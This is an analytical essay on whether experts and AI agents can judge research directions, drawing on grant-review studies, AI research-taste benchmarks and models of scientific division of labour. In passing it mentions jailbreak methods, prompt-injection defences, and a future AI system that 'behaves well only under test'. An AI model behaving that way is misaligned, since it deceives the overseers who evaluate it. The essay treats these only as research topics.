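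This probably explains part of Pier's result, but agreement was also low in an experiment where the proposals differed more. In that experiment, 412 scientists each reviewed three of 48 NIH proposals, half of which the NIH had turned down. *Individual versus general structured feedback to improve agreement in grant peer review* cites reliabilities of 0.18 to 0.37 for reviewers' average ratings in nine programmes at the US National Science Foundation, and 0.38 to 0.55 at the Austrian Science Fund.

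Reviewers seem to agree more about weak proposals than about strong ones. *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise on the Evaluation of Research Funding* compared pairs of reviewers on whether an application's score was good enough for funding. They agreed on 81–82% of the poorer applications but only 33–35% of the best, and expertise made almost no difference. Some of that gap may be due to chance, because two reviewers who rarely give a fundable score will often agree that an application doesn't deserve one.

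*Peer Review Evaluation Process of Marie Curie Actions*, however, found very high agreement among reviewers of applications to a large European Union programme, even before they met to discuss them. It suggests that the high quality of the proposals may be part of the reason. This is hard to reconcile with Erosheva and colleagues' argument, which implies that uniformly strong proposals should make agreement look worse.

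The newest study, *Why do reviewers disagree?* (Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues, 2026), looked for causes of disagreement in 134,991 reviews from four Norwegian funders. The factors tested included the reviewers' similarity, experience and expertise, the research area, and the depth of the review. Several had statistically significant effects, but most were small. So a funder probably can't remove much of the disagreement just by picking different reviewers. It may not want to remove all of it, either. *Registered report protocol*, a published plan for research on the same question, notes that peers with different expertise will notice different things.

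### Ideas before and after the experiment

In *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) tested more directly how well people judge ideas. They recruited 43 researchers to each carry out one idea for a new way of prompting language models. An AI agent running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet had written 24 of the ideas, and human experts had written the other 19. Expert reviewers had already scored all the ideas as proposals in an earlier study.

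Each researcher picked some preferred topics and received a random idea on one of them, without knowing whether a person or an AI had written it. They spent 103 hours on average running the experiments and writing a short paper, and could change details such as the datasets but not the core method. The papers and code were reviewed by 58 experts, who also didn't know where the ideas came from. Because the researchers couldn't pick the most attractive ideas, the study largely avoids selective observation.

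| Average score out of 10 | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.9 | 4.9 | 5.8 | 4.7 |
| Excitement | 4.4 | 4.5 | 5.7 | 3.9 |
| Effectiveness | 4.8 | 4.8 | 6.0 | 4.1 |
| Overall | 4.6 | 4.0 | 5.4 | 3.4 |

The AI ideas scored clearly higher than the human ideas as proposals, but their scores fell significantly more on all four measures after people tried the ideas. They ended up lower on every measure, though these final differences aren't statistically significant when each project is counted once. The study is good evidence that reviewers had overrated the AI ideas relative to the human ones, and weaker evidence that the human ideas were better.

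The reviewers' comments help to explain the drop. When they read only a proposal, they often assumed that the method would work. Once they saw results, they noticed weak baselines, heavy use of computing, and gains that were small or absent. Some AI proposals also called for more work than anyone could do in three months. One excited reviewers partly because it would have native speakers judge a model's answers, but the researcher had to use a language model as the judge instead. Researchers replaced human evaluation in this way for six AI ideas. Excluding these six ideas didn't change the main result.

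The scores before and after were only weakly related for individual ideas too. Overall scores had a correlation of 0.16 for human ideas and −0.09 for AI ideas. Excitement scores for the AI ideas had a correlation of −0.32, though with 24 ideas that could easily be chance. Noisy reviews also push correlations towards zero. If each set of scores had a reliability of 0.4, a true correlation of 0.5 would be measured as 0.2.

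Noise is a less likely explanation for the difference in averages, because reviewers' disagreements tend to cancel out as more of them read a proposal. A shared tendency to overrate AI-written proposals would remain in the average. Such a tendency fits Bowkis and colleagues' worry about AI work that looks right to reviewers. Si and colleagues tested only ideas about prompting from one AI agent, which ran on a model that is now old, so the size of the error could be quite different for other topics or agents.

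### Predicting which idea works better

Another way to test judgement is to ask experts to predict the results of experiments. *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* compares 25 researchers with a trained model on 45 pairs of ideas about language models. Both ideas in a pair had the same goal, such as getting past a chatbot's safeguards, and the task was to predict which had done better on a set of benchmarks. Five experts judged each pair, spending about nine minutes on it, and most had published on the topic.

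| Forecaster | Correct out of 45 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote of five experts | 22 | 48.9% |
| Best expert on each topic | 27 | 60.0% |
| Fine-tuned GPT-4.1 with a search tool | 29 | 64.4% |

The experts as a group did no better than chance. The team identified the best experts by their scores on these same pairs, which inflates the figure for them, but the model still did slightly better.

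But 45 pairs is a small test. Random guessing would get between 16 and 29 right about 95% of the time, so the model's score is at the edge of what luck could produce. The full test set of 1,585 pairs, where the model got 77% right, is better evidence of its ability. Most of that ability came from training on 6,000 earlier pairs, since GPT-4.1 with the same search tool got only 51.9% right without the training. The experts didn't take the full test and had no comparable training, so that result doesn't show how much better the model is than people.

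The model did less well on unpublished ideas from Si and colleagues' project. It correctly predicted whether an idea beat its baseline in 21 of 33 cases, or 63.6%. Coin flips would do at least that well about one time in twelve. The result is also hard to interpret without knowing how many of the ideas beat their baselines, because if most did not, always predicting failure would score well too.

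A model like this might still help researchers decide which experiment to run first. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* reports that small fine-tuned models can match or beat frontier models at a similar task, but acknowledges that it hasn't tested how much the small models would help researchers shortlist ideas.

### Agreement, forecasting and long-run worth

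These studies measure three different skills, and being good at one of them doesn't guarantee being good at the others.

Pier's study measured whether experts agree with one another, but the forecasting experiment shows that agreement can be a poor guide to accuracy. Individual experts sided with the majority of their group 75.1% of the time, yet the majority was right on fewer than half of the pairs. The 75.1% also makes agreement look stronger than it was, because each expert's own vote counts towards the majority. Five people tossing coins would side with their majority about 69% of the time.

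Forecasting an experiment's outcome is a separate skill, and the one with the clearest answers. People seem to be poor at it in AI research, at least when given nine minutes and a written summary, and training can make a model considerably better at it. But in these tests, as in others that use benchmark results, someone else had already chosen the problem.

Choosing a research direction depends mainly on predicting its long-run value. The grant and journal studies come closest to measuring this, and they suggest that reviewers have some skill on average but can't predict much about individual projects. But these studies measure value by citations and similar counts, and they cover only funded or published work.

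## What tests of AI research judgement have found

People aren't very good at judging research before they see its results, so an AI system might not need much skill to match them. Whether any system matches them depends a lot on how testers define a good choice. Some tests use citations or later papers. Others, all from 2026, use the preferences of safety researchers, the scores experiments reached, audits of finished experiments, grades from the people who first asked the question, or the outcome of a real research session.

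The results of these tests look contradictory. In one test, the best model agreed with safety researchers on about 60% of pairs of proposals, where chance would give 50%. In another, a newer model designed experiments more than twice as efficiently as human experts.

### Choosing between safety proposals

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tests whether models can predict which of two AI safety research proposals an experienced researcher preferred. The benchmark came out of Anthropic's fellowship programme in August and has 92 pairs of proposals.

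A language model wrote all the proposals in the benchmark. Baig and colleagues started with 93 projects that researchers at Anthropic, Redwood Research and the UK's AI Security Institute had pitched to fellows, and asked Claude Opus 4.6 what question might have led to each. One question was what research would help when defences against prompt injection do well on benchmarks but fail against new attacks once deployed. Claude then wrote 80 proposals per question, and several rounds of filtering left 135 proposals for 45 questions. One filter favoured proposals that resembled the human ones. Baig and colleagues thought this improved quality but reduced novelty, so the benchmark probably contains few unusual directions.

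Ten safety researchers with six months to four years of experience scored the proposals from 1 to 5. Four of them read the three proposals for each question, scored them alone and said how confident they were. They then split into pairs, discussed their disagreements and scored the proposals again.

The team measured agreement by comparing each researcher's preferences with those of the two people in the other pair, who hadn't been in the same conversation.

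| Agreement with researchers in the other pair | Any level of confidence | Strong confidence only |
|---|---|---|
| Before discussion | 53% | 59% |
| After discussion | 49% | 68% |

Discussion and the confidence filter together raised agreement from 53%, barely better than chance, to 68%. Discussion alone didn't help. Similarly, in the recreated NIH panels, discussion brought the members of each panel closer to agreement but didn't bring different panels any closer to each other. Perhaps discussion helped people work out when they had good reason to be confident. But the 68% comes from only about 60 comparisons, so its margin of error is about 12 points either way, and the rise from 59% could easily be noise.

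The team also recorded the conversations to see why people disagreed. In 17% of cases, one researcher had misread the proposal, and in 9%, one didn't know about relevant earlier work. A conversation can fix both problems. More often, the researchers had different expectations about the science, such as how well a technique would generalise (23%), or gave different weight to importance, tractability and novelty (21%).

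For the benchmark, Baig and colleagues kept only pairs in which one researcher felt strongly confident about both proposals and scored them at least two points apart. That left 166 pairs, but one proposal appeared in 40 of them. The team limited each proposal to ten appearances, which cut the total to 92.

Other researchers' scores agree with the benchmark's labels an estimated 77% of the time. In many pairs, no other researcher had read both proposals, so this estimate compares scores that may come from two different people. On the 50 pairs where another researcher had scored both, Baig and colleagues found 83% agreement. Both figures describe pairs that somebody found easy to separate, and agreement would probably be much lower on harder pairs.

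Nineteen models took the test and scored between about 41% and 60%, with Claude Fable 5 at the top. The margin of error for a model that guesses is

$$1.96 \times \sqrt{\frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{92}} \approx 0.10$$

or about 10 points either way. The true margin is wider, because many pairs share a proposal and so aren't independent. If all nineteen models had guessed at random, the best of them would typically have scored close to 60%. So the top score alone is weak evidence that any model has this skill. The evidence that models do worse than people is better, although the 77% has a margin of about 9 points too.

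Other results also suggest that Fable 5 has some skill. Its accuracy rose from 48% to 60% when it put more effort into reasoning, and from 46% to 58% in a harder version where it scored one proposal at a time. It was also right on 69% of the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions. That implies it was right on only about four of the other 18, which is much worse than guessing.

In those 18 pairs, both proposals answered the same question. The instructions told both researchers and models to judge the ideas, not how well they answered the question, but the models often judged how well they answered it. When the team hid the question, the models' accuracy on these pairs improved by 17 points. An automated researcher that made the same mistake could choose badly even when it understood the request. For example, a company that asks for work on new prompt-injection attacks wants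 the most useful project, which may not be the one that most closely fits the wording of the request.

Models also changed their stated probabilities by up to 25 points when the team swapped the order of the two proposals. Examples of the researchers' preferences helped some models but not others. Models often learned only simple rules from them, such as which techniques a particular researcher liked.

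One researcher supplied about 40% of the 92 labels, and three supplied 79 of them, so a model could lose marks for not sharing one person's taste. The labels also don't depend on how any of the projects turned out, so a model that disagrees with the researchers could be right.

The benchmark is also limited because a model wrote its 50 proposals. Half scored 1 or 2, where 1 means a typical idea from a language model, and only two scored 5, the level of a full-time safety researcher. So the benchmark mostly tests whether a model can tell weak proposals from decent ones, and rarely tests whether it can choose between two good ones.

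### Designing experiments for a fixed problem

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) scores what the experiments achieve, which avoids the question of whose preferences count. It defines research taste as the ability to pick interesting problems, design experiments and interpret the results. The benchmark, published in October, covers only experiment design and interpretation.

The test has eight tasks, each with a problem, some data and a scoring rule. The tasks are secret, to keep them out of models' training data, but Jaffe and Sherburn describe one they didn't use. In that task, the system has to choose 500 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of training text from a pool of about 5 billion in nine languages. The aim is for a small language model trained on that text to predict good writing in all nine languages as well as possible.

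A good programmer with poor judgement might do well on such a task, so the benchmark separates the two skills. The model being tested, called the Researcher, describes an experiment in words. A separate Coder, always Claude Opus 4.8, writes the code, runs it on a single GPU and reports the results. The Researcher then decides what to try next, and continues until it has used 40 hours of GPU time or five days have passed.

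The split doesn't seem to hold models back. Opus 4.8 did about equally well when it wrote and ran its own code.

For comparison, 24 human experts took the Researcher's role under the same limits, with at least two on each task. They had recently worked at places such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford, and the team paid them to read up on the subject first. The best human attempt at each task became the baseline.

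The main measure is the compute multiplier, which compares how much GPU time a model and the expert need to reach the same score. If *s* is the final score of whichever run did worse, then

$$\text{compute multiplier} = \frac{\text{GPU hours the expert needs to reach } s}{\text{GPU hours the model needs to reach } s}$$

The weaker run counts as having used its whole budget of 40 hours. If the expert finishes with a score of 1.0, and the model passes 1.0 after 20 hours and finishes with 1.5, the multiplier is 40/20 = 2. If the model instead finishes with 0.6, which the expert passed after 10 hours, the multiplier is 10/40 = 0.25.

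The overall figure is a geometric mean over runs and then over tasks, so a 4 on one task and a 0.25 on another average to 1. Models far from the experts' level are first compared with another model closer to their own level, and the result is converted.

Claude Opus 5.5 did best, with a multiplier of 2.30, so it needed less than half the GPU time of the best experts. The 95% interval is wide, from 1.15 to 4.37, because there are only eight tasks and a model's multiplier can vary greatly between them. GPT-4, from 2023, had a multiplier of 0.03. Opus 5.5 was also far cheaper than an expert, averaging $282 per run versus $9,123 including salary.

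Jaffe and Sherburn report that the compute multiplier of the leading models doubled about every 14 months until December 2025 and has doubled every 3.0 months since (95% interval 1.7 to 5.0). But the models' final scores relative to the experts', ignoring GPU time, have doubled every 14.6 months over the whole period, with no clear change of pace.

Models are quickly getting better at reaching a given score, but their best results are improving much more slowly, because progress on a task usually slows down during a run. Suppose an expert reaches 0.95 after 20 hours and needs another 20 to reach 1.0. A model that finishes with 0.95 has a multiplier of 20/40 = 0.5, while one that finishes with 1.0 has a multiplier of 1. The multiplier has doubled, but the final score has risen by only about 5%.

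All of these results depend on someone having supplied a good score, but researchers often have to invent their own. Jaffe and Sherburn therefore made harder versions of four tasks, in which the model knew that a hidden score existed but not how it worked. Claude Opus 5's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and the older Opus 4.5's fell from 0.14 to 0.057. With only four tasks, neither drop is statistically significant. The experts didn't try the harder versions, so nobody knows whether their performance would have fallen as much.

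Without a score to follow, both models built their own tests in almost every run. Opus 5 often used public datasets that matched its guess about the hidden data. Opus 4.5 mostly tested on a part of its training data that it had set aside, and those results often predicted the real score poorly. Choosing a measure of success is part of choosing a research direction, so this small experiment comes closer to testing direction judgement than the rest of the benchmark does.

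The models didn't need new ideas to do well. Another model classified 540 of their final submissions by novelty and looked through about 1,600 experiments from the best runs. It found no component in either set that wasn't already in the literature. Most of the stronger submissions combined known methods. The human experts' submissions contained no invented components either, so this isn't evidence that models are less inventive than people. Invention may not help on a fixed problem with 40 hours of GPU time.

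The experts were still better at deciding whether a result meant anything. In the transcripts Jaffe and Sherburn reviewed, the experts with the strongest runs began by measuring how much the score varied between repeats of the same experiment, and later ignored any single improvement smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a different random seed.

### Running every experiment an agent proposes

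*RTASTE* (Kanke, 2026) gave agents more freedom to choose what to study. Each agent read a recent paper about language and AI, along with its code, and proposed five small experiments inspired by it. For each experiment, the agent stated in advance what result it was testing for and how likely it thought that result was. It then ranked the five from most to least worth pursuing.

Six models did this for seven papers, once as a single agent and once as a team of agents running on the same model. One attempt failed, leaving 83 sets of five experiments. A separate agent then attempted all 415 experiments, including the ones ranked last. The agents' rankings therefore didn't determine which outcomes were observed, which avoids the selection problem that makes grant records so hard to interpret.

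Three models audited the results, and two of them also searched for earlier work on the same ideas. They judged 194 of the 415 experiments to be sound, valuable and new. Of these, 73 also went beyond the original paper in a way few researchers would think of. About two thirds of all the experiments built on the paper, a quarter checked one of its claims, and only 5% opened a direction that the paper merely suggested.

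The agents weren't clearly good at choosing between their own ideas. Their top choice was the auditors' favourite in 38% of sets, compared with 20% for a random pick. But taking the experiment the agent wrote first would have done about as well, since the agent's top choice was better by 3 percentage points (95% interval −8 to 15). The top choice was also no more likely than a random pick to be sound, valuable and new.

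Agents may show their judgement by writing their best idea first, but they also write the obvious ideas first. Kanke had the models list obvious follow-ups to each paper, and 61% of the experiments that agents wrote first were on those lists, compared with 35% of those they wrote last. The auditors also tended to rank obvious experiments higher, so the 38% may partly reflect a preference that language models share.

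A human judge could have helped to settle this, but all the judges were models. Two of the three auditors had also proposed experiments, and the auditors saw the results before they ranked the experiments. They tended to favour experiments whose results matched what the agent had specified, which makes a safe experiment look like a better choice than it was.

The strictness of an agent's own test could also affect whether it succeeded. In four of the sets, agents tested whether a model's own mistakes harm its output more than random mistakes of the same size. The reviewing models rated all four results as supporting the idea. Three of the agents had set a threshold of 5 percentage points for the difference and met it, while the fourth had set a threshold of 8 and missed it.

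The agents' forecasts were better than a simple base rate. Kanke scored them with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, where lower is better. The agents scored 0.192 and the base rate 0.240. But a fresh copy of the same model, which had read only the paper and the five descriptions, did about as well, so the agents' own reading and literature searches didn't measurably improve their forecasts.

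Poor ranking may not matter much for experiments this small. Having one agent propose five experiments and another run them cost about $15 on average, or $3 per experiment, so a company could run all five. This supports Anthropic's idea of brute force, at least until the company has to pick one result for a larger study, which would cost far more.

### Grades from the people who asked the question

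An agent can run good small experiments even if it can't carry out a whole research project. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* with questions from two unpublished papers, so the agents couldn't find the answers online. The papers' authors had spent months on these questions. One was about the personas that language models adopt and how to control them. The other was how to detect when the data given to a model for analysing tables differs from the data it was built on.

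For each question, an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, GPU time and $3,000 worth of model use to write a paper good enough for a top conference. One of the original authors then graded each paper as a reviewer would. The two papers scored 2 ("reject") and 1 ("strong reject") out of 6.

Both graders said their own early ideas had resembled the agents' first hypotheses. But the agents tested these hypotheses on small, hand-picked or artificial datasets, gave up on them too quickly, and moved on to something less ambitious. David Africa, who graded the personas paper, wrote that the hypotheses "grew narrower and less interesting as it discarded each one".

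The personas agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. The other agent rejected six approaches in its first 14 hours. It had more than 100 hours left, but it spent them on a paper arguing that the kind of detector it was looking for couldn't work.

The agents could ask a copy of the model to review their drafts. Over many rounds, the reviewer never recommended acceptance, and it raised many of the faults that the human graders later found. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. Kirgis and colleagues point out that these results don't show how good the AI reviews were, because both papers were bad and a reviewer that rejected everything would have done just as well.

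In the earlier deception project example, these failures would belong under method, measure of success and when to stop, so they don't show whether the agents would have picked a good problem. They fit the conclusion in *IdeaTaste* that agents find a field's directions more easily than its approaches.

The team repeated one of the experiments with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and different software, and saw many of the same failures. The Claude agents had underspent, using less than half of their budget, but GPT-5.6 Sol used up its $3,000 in just over two days, mostly on trying out ideas, and had little left to test the best one properly.

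Two papers are a very small sample, and Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge their possible biases. The graders knew that an AI had written the papers, and they might have preferred their own approach to the question. Africa had argued earlier in the year that strategic judgement would probably be the last part of research to be automated. Some of the team's core members are known to doubt that runaway self-improvement by AI is close. The agents also had to submit a paper, so they couldn't report that they had found nothing worth publishing. But two scores this low are hard to explain by bias alone, and the team has released the reviews so that others can check them.

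### The next step in a research session

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, includes a test of much smaller decisions. The company picked 129 moments from real sessions in which its researchers had worked with Claude on open-ended problems, such as finding out why a training run kept crashing. At each of these moments, the researcher had taken a detour. The company showed various models the work up to that point and asked what they would do next. Another Claude, which could see how the session had ended, judged whether the model or the researcher had the better idea.

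Claude Opus 4.5's suggested next step beat the researcher's 51% of the time, and the newer Claude Mythos Preview's did so 64% of the time. Anthropic acknowledges that this comparison favours the models, because it deliberately picked moments when the researcher's choice had room for improvement. It also ran the same test on 127 moments when the researcher's next step had been strong, and the models' suggestions won only about 20% of the time.

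A rough calculation combines the two results. Suppose that Mythos Preview wins 64% of the time when the researcher is about to take a detour and 20% of the time otherwise. If *d* is the share of steps that are detours, it wins overall when

$$0.64d + 0.20(1 - d) > 0.5$$

which requires *d* to be above about 68%. Skilled researchers probably don't go wrong that often, so the 64% doesn't show that the model has better judgement than they do.

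The improvement from 51% to 64% is more informative, since both models were tested on the same moments. But the judge was also a Claude model, and it was shown only the outcome of the researcher's choice, so it had to guess what would have happened if the researcher had followed the model's suggestion. Anthropic calls the result an early signal and says people are still better at choosing which problems matter.

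### Why the results seem to conflict

These tests used different models, but that doesn't fully explain why their results differ, because results also varied across the three tests that Claude Opus 4.8 took. Jaffe and Sherburn measured its compute multiplier at 0.84, with an interval from 0.45 to 1.78, which is close to that of their best experts. But Baig and colleagues couldn't distinguish its choices between safety proposals from guesses, and it wrote the two papers that were rejected in Kirgis and colleagues' test.

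A better explanation is that the tests ask for different kinds of choice.

| Test | What the AI chose | Who chose the problem | Feedback before the final choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baig and colleagues | The better of two proposals | Whoever wrote the question, and the model that wrote the proposals | None |
| Jaffe and Sherburn | A series of experiments | The testers | A score for each submission, except in the harder versions |
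| Kanke | Five experiments and their order | The agent, starting from a given paper | None |
| Kirgis and colleagues | Hypotheses, experiments and conclusions | The authors of the original papers | Its own results and AI reviews, but no reliable score |
| Anthropic | The next step in a session | The researcher | The work so far |

Choosing experiments for a given problem is a different skill from choosing the problem. In TasteVal, somebody has already decided what is worth improving and how to measure it. A Researcher that makes a poor choice soon gets a poor score and can try something else, though a high compute multiplier still takes skill because wasted experiments lower it. A company deciding which safety problem to work on gets no such score and may not find out for years whether it chose well.

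Jaffe and Sherburn say their benchmark doesn't measure the ability to pick problems worth solving. When they put their faster growth rate into an existing forecasting model, its median date for superintelligent AI moved from mid-2030 to late 2028. They call this a naive extrapolation, not a forecast. It assumes that the skills they didn't measure, including the choice of problems, improve at the same rate as the ones they did.

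The agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested had a clear question from the start but still failed, partly because they had to decide for themselves what evidence would answer it. Results on the harder TasteVal tasks suggest the same difficulty. The evidence from both is thin, but it suggests that AI systems do much better when somebody else has chosen both the problem and the measure of success. In the two experiments that supporters of checkable research rely on, by Wen, Chen and their colleagues, the agents were given both.

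These tests don't show that people are better than AI at choosing problems. The human score of 77% in TASTE measures how well researchers agree with one another on clear cases, and nobody knows how often they were right. In TasteVal, where judgements could be checked against results, the best model did better than the experts, but the experts weren't choosing the problem either.

Kanke suggests a test that would be closer to real research. An agent would divide a fixed budget among its own experiments and could change its plans after the first results. Human researchers would get the same budget. A bad choice would use up money that could have gone to a better one. But the agent could fund only experiments it had thought of.

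## Whether poor choices of direction get corrected

A whole laboratory of agents could overlook the same direction. People who favour starting with checkable research can reasonably answer that scientists have often chosen badly and recovered. When a poor direction stops giving good results and another starts giving them, researchers switch to the better one.

Researchers do correct poor choices of direction, but not reliably. Correction is likely when tests take few resources, failure is easy to see, somebody is already working on a rival approach, and there is enough time. When only some of these conditions hold, correction can be very slow, as it was with the luminiferous aether.

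### Eighty-six years of the aether

Physicists had good reasons to believe in the aether. Augustin-Jean Fresnel's work on diffraction, which won a French Academy of Sciences prize in 1819, helped persuade them that light was a wave, and every other wave they knew travelled through something. The Earth should have been moving through the aether at about its orbital speed, a ten-thousandth of the speed of light. James Clerk Maxwell pointed out in 1879 that the effect on a measurement made on Earth would depend on the square of that fraction, one part in a hundred million, which he thought was too small to detect.

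Albert Michelson built an instrument to detect it. It split a beam of light, sent the halves along two perpendicular arms and recombined them, so that any difference in travel time would shift a pattern of bright and dark fringes. When he turned the instrument by 90 degrees, the pattern should have moved by

$$\Delta N = \frac{2L}{\lambda} \cdot \frac{v^2}{c^2}$$

fringes, where *L* is the length of each light path, *λ* the wavelength, *v* the Earth's speed and *c* the speed of light. His first attempt, in 1881, wasn't sensitive enough. In 1887 he and Edward Morley used mirrors to stretch each path to 11 metres, which gave a predicted shift of 0.4 fringes. They found at most a twentieth of that.

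This was a clear failure, but most physicists kept believing in the aether. George FitzGerald in 1889 and Hendrik Lorentz in 1892 each suggested that objects shrink in the direction they are moving, by just enough to hide the effect. In 1905, 86 years after Fresnel's prize and 18 years after the best test, Albert Einstein published a theory that worked without an aether. Lorentz held on to some version of the aether until he died in 1928.

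Checking the results of the aether period more carefully wouldn't have done much to correct physicists' direction, because many of the results were right. Maxwell worked out his equations of electromagnetism partly by imagining mechanical models of the aether, and physicists still use the equations. It is debatable whether the aether was even a bad direction, since so much good physics came out of it.

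| Condition | The aether | Safety research on today's models | Safety research on future systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests are cheap | Only once Michelson had his instrument | Often; Chen and colleagues needed about half an hour on one GPU per method | Only on stand-ins, since the system doesn't exist yet |
| Failure is easy to see | Yes, in 1887, but physicists could explain it away | Often, if somebody compares several benchmarks | Perhaps not, if the system behaves well only under test |
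| Rivals are at work | No complete rival until 1905 | Yes, people pursue several agendas | Depends on how varied the researchers are |
| There is time | Yes, nobody came to harm while physicists were wrong | Usually | Perhaps only months between one generation and the next |

Supporters of checkable research therefore have a strong case where today's models are concerned. If a training method for reducing sycophancy turns out to be a dead end, somebody will probably notice within weeks. For future systems, the first two conditions look unlikely to be met. The fourth depends largely on how fast companies choose to move. A research programme can do most about the third, because it can decide how many different approaches to keep pursuing.

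### How credit spreads researchers out

Kitcher (1990), in *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, pointed out that if every scientist sensibly picks the best-supported approach, they all pick the same one, and nobody develops an alternative in case it fails. He was glad that Joseph Priestley and a few other chemists were still defending the phlogiston theory of combustion in the 1790s, even though they were probably being unreasonable and the theory was wrong. In the 1920s and 1930s, geophysicists had apparently rigorous proofs that no force could move continents, but a few geologists, notably Alexander du Toit, kept working on continental drift, which was eventually accepted.

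Kitcher's explanation is that scientists also want credit. In his model, *N* chemists are trying to find the structure of a molecule, and each chooses one of two methods. If *n* of them use method *i*, it succeeds with probability

$$p_i(n) = p_i\,(1 - e^{-kn})$$

where $p_i$ is the method's chance of success with unlimited effort and *k* is how quickly extra workers help. Whoever finds the structure wins a prize, and everyone using the successful method has an equal chance of being that person. To keep the algebra simple, Kitcher assumes that the two methods can't both work.

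Suppose, with invented numbers, that there are 20 chemists, the methods' best chances are 50% and 30%, and *k* is 0.5. If all 20 use the better method, each has a 2.5% chance of the prize. The first to switch would have an 11.8% chance, because she would be the only one using the other method. Others follow until switching no longer improves a chemist's chance.

| How the chemists choose | Better method | Worse method | Chance that somebody succeeds |
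|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone picks the better method | 20 | 0 | 50.0% |
| Everyone chases the prize | 13 | 7 | 79.0% |
| A planner divides them as well as possible | 11 | 9 | 79.5% |

Selfish chemists do almost as well as the planner, but this depends on the first one to switch methods having a decent chance of the prize while working alone. Kitcher also considers methods that yield very little until enough people work on them. Suppose each method needs ten workers to reach its full potential, and a lone worker achieves only 2.8% of it. The first chemist to switch would then have a 0.8% chance of the prize, which is worse than staying put, so nobody moves. Four chemists who switched together would each have a 2.6% chance, slightly better than if they had stayed. Kitcher therefore saw some use in laboratory directors who can take their whole group with them.

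Michael Strevens took the argument further in *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science* (2003). Scientists give the credit for a discovery to whoever makes it first, and almost none to those close behind. Strevens treats this rule as a way of dividing effort between research programmes so that society benefits as much as possible. Society gains little from a second discovery of the same thing, so it makes some sense to reward only the first. The rule also gives scientists who would probably come second in a crowded programme a reason to consider another.

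*Novelty versus Replicability* (2017) argues that the same rule, by rewarding only the first discoverer, systematically discourages people from checking each other's findings, and that Kitcher's and Strevens's case tacitly assumes those findings replicate. Automated researchers could help, since they have no careers to protect and will rerun other people's experiments.

But agents with no career concerns also have no reason to avoid crowded directions. If a company rewards each agent for results that pass checks, an agent loses nothing by doing what a hundred others are doing. The company could copy Kitcher's prize by splitting the reward among all the agents that pursued the same direction. Or it could assign directions, as Wen and colleagues did when they gave nine agents nine different starting suggestions. Assigning directions makes the company the planner in the table, which is fine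 as long as its list includes the neglected direction.

### When it helps to talk less

Researchers can also lose a good option by learning too much from one another. Zollman (2007) found this in *The communication structure of epistemic communities*, using a computer model that two economists had devised.

In the usual illustration, doctors know that drug A works half the time, but not whether a new drug, B, is slightly better or slightly worse. Each doctor starts with a random opinion about B, prescribes whichever drug she thinks is better, and updates her opinion using her own results and those of the colleagues she is in touch with. In the simulations, B was better and worked 50.1% of the time.

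Only doctors who prescribe B learn anything about it. If they have a run of bad luck and everybody hears about it, everybody may switch to A, and then nobody will gather new evidence that could bring them back. If each doctor talks to only two others, the bad news reaches fewer people, some keep prescribing B, and their later results can persuade the rest to switch back. Zollman found that loosely connected groups settled on the better option more often but took longer. In later work, he found that doctors with stubborn opinions could also keep B in use.

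Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor reran the model with many other settings for *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (2017) and found that the benefit of limiting communication mostly disappears. It appears only when learning is very hard, with few researchers, little data in each round and almost no difference between the options. In the original model, the two drugs' success rates differed by only about 0.1 percentage points. If a doctor treats 1,000 patients, chance alone typically moves her success rate by about 1.6 percentage points, 16 times that gap. When the gap is larger, or the groups or samples are bigger, limiting communication only slows researchers down. Rosenstock and colleagues conclude that the model describes something that might happen in real communities, but that there are better ways to handle hard problems than limiting communication.

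Keeping doubtful options open also has a drawback. In *How Should We Promote Transient Diversity in Science?*, Wu and O'Connor (2022) warn that whatever keeps a community diverse can stop it from agreeing quickly on a theory that works.

The criticism seems decisive for automated research on a task with a good score, because agents can run hundreds of experiments, the differences between methods are often large, and sharing results is clearly useful. Choosing a safety problem is much more like the hard case, because the evidence is thin and slow to arrive. Even there, limiting communication would work only if the agents disagreed to begin with. Zollman's doctors start with random opinions, but copies of one model start with much the same opinions, and limiting communication wouldn't make them more varied.

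### Twenty agents and one neglected direction

A small calculation with invented numbers shows how much this matters. Suppose a direction is worth trying but looks unattractive, so that any given agent has only a 10% chance of trying it. If 20 agents choose independently, the chance that at least one tries it is

$$1 - 0.9^{20} \approx 0.88$$

If all 20 always make the same choice, the chance is 10%, exactly as if there were one agent.

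Real agents would fall somewhere in between, since even copies of one model vary from run to run. They may also share a blind spot. If there is a 50% chance that their training has made them all overlook the direction, and otherwise each has a 20% chance of trying it, each agent still has a 10% chance overall.

| How the choices are related | 20 agents | 1,000 agents |
|---|---|---|
| All independent | 88% | Almost 100% |
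| Shared blind spot half the time | 49% | 50% |
| Four different models, with copies of each always agreeing | 34% | 34% |
| All the same | 10% | 10% |

Adding more agents helps only in the first row. A thousand agents with correlated choices explore less than their number suggests, just as ten correlated safety papers provide less evidence than they seem to. Even if one agent tries the direction, somebody still has to notice that it went well.

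### How varied AI-written ideas are

How close real agents come to the bottom row has to be measured. In *AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration*, Tang and Yang (2026) collected 219,655 research ideas from five language models and five ways of prompting them, across 155 research areas in 12 fields. Each idea started from five published papers. They used a program to turn every idea and every human paper into a point in a space where texts with similar meanings lie close together, then measured the average distance between points.

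Within a research area, the average distance between AI-written ideas was 0.554, about 7.5% less than the 0.599 between human papers. Ideas from different models were 0.570 apart, so using several models adds some variety, but not as much as human papers have. The AI ideas were also closer to their starting papers (a distance of 0.322) than later human papers citing those same papers were (0.410).

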